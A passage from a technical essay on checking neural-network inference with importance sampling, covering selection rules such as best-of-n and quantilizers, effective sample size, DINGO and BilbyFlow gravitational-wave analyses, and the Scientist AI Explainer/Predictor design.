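|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 0.45 | – | – |
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.62 | n = 50 | 0.07 |
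| Soft best-of-n with very many candidates | λ ≈ 4.6 | 0.59 | λ = 50 | 0.08 |
| Pessimism with very many candidates | β ≈ 0.13 | 0.65 | β = 0.005 | 0.23 |
| Quantilizer | top 31% | 0.69 | top 5% | 0 |

The quantilizer does best here because the score's mistakes are all at the very top of the ranking, and the quantilizer gives the top no extra weight. If the mistakes were elsewhere, the order of the rules could change. All the rules fail when the setting is too strong, and finding a good setting requires some true values, which for an inference network would be exact posterior weights for at least some hypotheses.

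### Keeping the best of many samples

These protections apply only to the distribution the system draws from, and a later step can undo them. Suppose a sampler in the three-fault example draws several faults in proportion to the faulty score, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A single draw is fault C 57% of the time, but with five draws, C appears at least once, and is therefore kept, 98.6% of the time. The system as a whole is then a maximizer, even though the network still samples as it was trained to.

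The same step helps in the example with a million poor hypotheses. The good hypothesis gets about 2% of the draws, so a system that draws 140 times and keeps the highest-scoring hypothesis finds the good one about 95% of the time.

Counting the score twice can have a similar effect, though less obviously. This happens when a system draws many hypotheses in proportion to their scores and then weights each draw by its score again. The result is the same as sampling with λ = 2, which lowers the average true probability in the three-fault example from 0.18 to 0.10. A plain average over the draws avoids the problem. The 2026 Scientist AI design uses such an average, so it stays close to sampling unless someone replaces the average with the best-scoring set of statements.

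In a system made of separate parts, developers can read the code to see whether it averages the draws or keeps the best one. If a network searches internally, the equivalent step could happen in any layer, and a loss on the network's outputs would not rule that out.

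## Checking proposed hypotheses against prior and likelihood

Drawing more samples from a faulty score does not correct the answer, because the score still determines how much each hypothesis counts. Statisticians often have a network propose hypotheses and a program outside the network compute each one's weight from its prior and likelihood.

### Proposal and verdict

A score is used only to propose hypotheses if replacing it with another score would leave the answer unchanged in the long run, provided both scores sometimes lead to every hypothesis that matters. If the replacement changes the answer, the score is helping to determine it. In the three-fault example, the likelihood score helps determine the answer when the network gives fault C a probability of 0.571. The score would be used only to propose faults if the network listed them and a program multiplied each fault's base rate by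 its likelihood.

With three faults, the program could compute all three weights and divide by their sum. When there are too many hypotheses to list, it has to sample them and correct for how often the network proposes each one.

### Reweighting the draws

Let W(h) be the posterior weight of hypothesis h, Z the sum of all the weights, and q(h) the probability that the network proposes h. Suppose we want the posterior average of some quantity f(h), such as the probability that h gives to a wet road. Multiplying and dividing by q(h) gives

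Σ [W(h)/Z] f(h) = (1/Z) Σ q(h) [W(h)/q(h)] f(h).

The sum on the right is an average over the network's own proposals, so a program can estimate it from n draws. Setting f(h) = 1 shows that Z is the average of W(h)/q(h) over the same proposals. With importance weights wᵢ = W(hᵢ)/q(hᵢ), the estimate is therefore

Σ wᵢ f(hᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

This is self-normalized importance sampling. It does not require the exact value of Z, and it corrects for a hypothesis the network proposes too often by giving each of its draws less weight.

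A typical set of 100 draws from the faulty score in the three-fault example looks like this.

| Fault | Draws | Posterior weight | Proposal probability | Importance weight | Corrected share | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0.180 | 0.143 | 1.26 | 0.798 | 0.804 |
| B | 29 | 0.036 | 0.286 | 0.126 | 0.165 | 0.161 |
| C | 57 | 0.008 | 0.571 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The importance weights are proportional to the base rates, which are exactly what the score left out.

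The correction has a cost, because nearly all the weight falls on the 14 draws of fault A. If single draws have variance σ², an average with these weights has a variance of about σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An ordinary average of m draws has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size n_eff equals n if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. The ratio n_eff/n is called the sample efficiency. For the faulty score, the average weight is 0.224 and the average squared weight is 0.2314, so the sample efficiency is 0.224²/0.2314 = 0.217. The 100 draws are equivalent to about 22 draws from the exact posterior.

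### Hypotheses that never appear

Reweighting can't restore a hypothesis that the network never proposes. Suppose the network proposes fault B a third of the time, C two thirds of the time, and A never. As in the earlier case where the search could consider only B and C, the corrected answer divides all the probability between those two. The efficiency rises to 49%, more than twice its value when A was among the proposals, because B and C alone are easier to balance. The estimate of Z falls from 0.224 to 0.044, but nobody would notice without another estimate for comparison.

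Proposing A very rarely is almost as bad. If its proposal probability is 1 in 1,000, then 90% of batches of 100 draws don't contain it, and their estimated efficiency is again about 49%, although the true efficiency is 0.15%. In a batch with one draw of A, that draw gets about 98% of the weight and the effective sample size drops to about 1. A low estimate is therefore a useful warning, but a high one is reassuring only if there is another reason to believe the proposals cover the posterior.

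The method also requires q(h) and the hypotheses themselves. If a network searches internally and outputs only a probability, an outside program has no list of candidates to reweight. The program could prompt the network to write out hypotheses, but these may not be the ones the network used internally.

### Gravitational waves

Astronomers have used this method on real data. Merging black holes send out gravitational waves, which detectors record as a faint signal in noise. A hypothesis about the merger consists of about fifteen numbers, including the masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. A program can compute the expected wave for any hypothesis, and a model of the detector noise then gives the likelihood of the recorded data.

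*Swift sky localization of gravitational waves using deep learning seeded importance sampling* (2021) describes an early version, which reweighted a network's approximate sky map to obtain the exact posterior. Some of the maps were too crude for this to be efficient. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022), Dax, Green and colleagues extended the approach to all the parameters, using a network called DINGO.

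DINGO with reweighting was used to analyse 42 mergers with two wave models. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one model and 4.4% with the other, typically from 100,000 proposals per event. With the slower model, standard samplers would have taken several months per event, while DINGO with reweighting took about ten hours on 64 processor cores.

For the event GW151012, Dax and colleagues compared the estimated distribution of each parameter with the one from a long MCMC run, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Reweighting reduced the largest divergence for any parameter from 0.053 to 0.002 nats.

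DINGO's training also gives a reason to expect its proposals to cover the posterior. Every simulated training example includes the true parameters, so a network that gives them almost no probability gets a very high loss. But this penalty is a strong constraint only for signals like those in training, so the network could still miss part of the posterior for an unfamiliar signal.

If DINGO's proposals missed part of the posterior, the estimate of Z would be too low. There was a possible sign of this: a standard sampler gave values of Z that were higher by roughly one standard error for both events on which Dax and colleagues compared the methods. For GW151012, they built new proposals from the standard sampler's results and reweighted those. This gave a logarithm of Z of −16,412.89, compared with −16,412.88 from DINGO's proposals. They take this agreement as evidence against a bias, but note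 that the two calculations are not fully independent.

Some of the worst failures were easy to detect. The efficiency was about 0.001% on data that contained a burst of detector noise and no signal. With 100,000 draws, that is an effective sample size of one, the lowest possible value. The efficiency was about 0.01% on data that the researchers had altered to mislead the network, and it was also low for several real events with known data problems.

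A low efficiency does not identify the cause, which may be a weak network, bad data or a poor model of the wave. In *BilbyFlow*, a later study by Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026), GW200208_222617 had the lowest efficiency of 38 real events, at 0.11%. DINGO had reached 7.4% on the same event with the same wave model, so the cause was probably the newer network's proposal and not the data.

BilbyFlow brings the method to Bilby, a software package that many gravitational-wave astronomers use. Its median efficiency on the 38 events was 7%, and 29 events exceeded the 1% that Pinchbeck and colleagues regard as good. The median for simulated signals was lower, at 1.5%. Pinchbeck and colleagues suggest that real detections tend to be signals that the network handles well.

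The researchers also deliberately trained the network on a wrong prior. Nearby mergers produce the strongest signals and are the hardest to fit, but they are rare under the realistic prior, so the researchers made them more common in training. They then restored the realistic prior by reweighting. Without the reweighting, the wrong prior would distort every answer, much as ignoring the base rates does in the three-fault example.

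Reweighting uses up some of the time that amortization saves. BilbyFlow can propose thousands of hypotheses in about a second, but computing their likelihoods takes far longer. Getting 10,000 effective draws took between 3 minutes and 35 hours on 16 cores, depending on the efficiency.

The accuracy of the corrected posterior also depends on the likelihood. Pinchbeck and colleagues added simulated signals to real detector noise, which contains disturbances that the standard noise model leaves out. The efficiencies were close to those in ideal noise, but the corrected posteriors were slightly overconfident in their tails. Efficiency measures how well the proposals match the assumed model, so it can stay the same when that model is wrong. The evidence about the tails is limited because the effective sample size in these tests averaged only 15 draws per signal.

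### When another network supplies the likelihood

Gravitational-wave astronomers can compute the likelihood without using the network that made the proposals. Kühmichel and colleagues recommend correcting doubtful posteriors with a form of importance sampling, but only when a likelihood is available. Many of the theories that Scientist AI is meant to consider have no computable likelihood.

For such theories, the 2025 design relies on the inference machine's estimate of the likelihood. Suppose the inference machine puts the likelihood of fault A at 0.02 instead of 0.2. The weights become 0.018, 0.036 and 0.008, and A's probability falls from 0.804 to 0.290. If the world model, which proposes the theories, has learned from the same estimates, it proposes A 29% of the time. The importance weights are then all equal and the efficiency is 100%, because the two networks agree, even though both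 are wrong about A.

In the 2026 design, the Explainer proposes statements and the Predictor supplies their truth values and the final probability. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation and not as a separate source of truth. With an exact Predictor, the choice of statements would not affect the average answer at all. In the wet lawn example, the Explainer might ask whether it rained, which has a probability of 0.6. The probability of a wet road is then

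0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

If it asks about the sprinkler instead, the Predictor needs the probability of a wet road when the sprinkler did not run, which is 0.70. The result is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.58.

The answers agree because each statement is either true or false, and these two cases cover every possibility. Leaving a statement out of the Explainer's output therefore doesn't rule it out, whereas importance sampling does rule out a hypothesis that isn't proposed. The Predictor still has to account for the omitted statement, even though the Explainer doesn't supply it.

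An imperfect Predictor may fail to do so. If it accounts for rain only when rain is mentioned, it might put the probability of a wet road without the sprinkler at 0.3, which lowers the answer to 0.26. Asking about rain would avoid this error, but it would not correct a wrong probability for rain. If the Predictor gives rain a probability of 0.3, the answer is 0.34, and averaging more rounds only brings the result closer to 0.34. The Explainer's score is therefore only a proposal, and the final answer still depends on what the Predictor has learned.

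The choice of statements could also make the Predictor's errors worse. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested looking for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of a prediction. But a statement can also do this by making the Predictor overconfident. An Explainer trained this way might come to favour such statements, much as a search can exploit a learned verifier. This is a conjecture, and a penalty for inconsistent probabilities would counteract this tendency.

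### Theories that are cheap to compute with

The 2025 paper predicts that the inference machine will underestimate the likelihoods of theories that are hard to compute with. Detailed theories often give high probability to only a few possible observations, and an inference machine with limited compute will tend to miss those observations.

A similar problem arises when a theory leaves many facts open. Suppose a detailed theory produces the observed data under only one in 1,000 possible settings of those facts, so its likelihood is 0.001. A rougher theory has a likelihood of 0.0005, and computing it takes one step. With equal priors, the detailed theory should have a posterior probability of two thirds.

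A program that tries 100 random settings finds no match 90% of the time. It then estimates the detailed theory's likelihood as zero and gives the rougher theory all the probability. In most of the remaining cases, it finds one match and estimates the likelihood as 0.01, which is ten times too high. The estimate is still right on average. With 10,000 tries, the program would find about ten matches and get the likelihood roughly right.

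The designers themselves describe this divergence from the exact posterior and consider it useful, though they argue for it on general grounds and not from measurements. In their example of quantum physics and chemistry, the quantum equations still work for small systems, through simulation, and chemistry replaces them only when simulation requires too much computation. For still larger systems, biology replaces chemistry and is used to predict more abstract properties. On this view, the best theory depends on the question and the computation available.

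The argument is convincing for predictions, because if a system cannot work out what a theory implies, giving that theory its full posterior probability adds a bad guess to the average. But the most useful theory for prediction need not be the most probable one. For example, a system should not deny that quantum physics is true of a large molecule just because the calculation takes a lot of computation.

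Chemistry is also a favourable example because it approximates quantum physics, so preferring it changes most predictions very little. The bias matters more when the theory that takes less compute disagrees with the one that takes more. In the example of the security monitor that reads server logs, this kind of bias favoured a faulty disk and cut the probability of an intruder from 50% to 4.7%. If serious damage has a probability of 0.2 with an intruder and 0.001 with a faulty disk, the risk of damage is about 10% under the exact posterior and about 1% under the biased one.

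Bengio and colleagues expect the bias to count against theories that need more computation than the data require, and they connect this with their argument that honest theories without hidden agendas will be favoured. That may help if the extra computation serves no purpose. In the server example, however, there might really be an intruder, and simulating a capable adversary's planning takes a lot of computation.

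The formal target in the 2026 paper is the exact posterior, which contains no penalty for computation. By that standard, the preference for theories that need little computation is an error, and it should shrink as the available computation grows. Researchers could look for this error by estimating a theory's likelihood with more and more computation. If the estimate keeps rising, the earlier values were probably too low.

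### Checks that do not depend on the score

The check is most complete when the likelihood can be computed, because every proposed hypothesis can then be given a weight. The gravitational-wave studies show that this can work well when the proposal probabilities are also known, the proposals cover the posterior and the noise model is roughly right. If a theory is stated in ordinary language, somebody first has to translate it into a model that assigns the data a definite probability, and an error in that translation would affect every later step.

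The executed computations, proofs and direct measurements that the 2026 design accepts as facts can also test a hypothesis that a network has proposed.

If the hypothesis is that a program returns 7 for a given input, running the program on that input settles the question, whatever score the network gave the hypothesis. A successful run doesn't establish what the program does on other inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. A correct proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so searching through more candidates does not make a false result more likely to pass. But failing to find a proof does not show that the statement is false, and a valid proof is of little use if the formal statement differs from what people meant to ask.

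Most hypotheses about the world cannot be settled by proof or computation, so testing them requires new measurements. Suppose a technician tests the stopped machine, using a test that comes out positive with probability 0.9 under fault A and 0.1 under fault C. Under the likelihood score, C was four times as probable as A. One positive result multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, making A 2.25 times as probable as C. A second, independent positive result raises this to about 20 times. The evidence overcomes the bad starting score, provided that the test's error rates are right and somebody thought of fault A. A test that gives the same result under both faults would leave the wrong odds unchanged.
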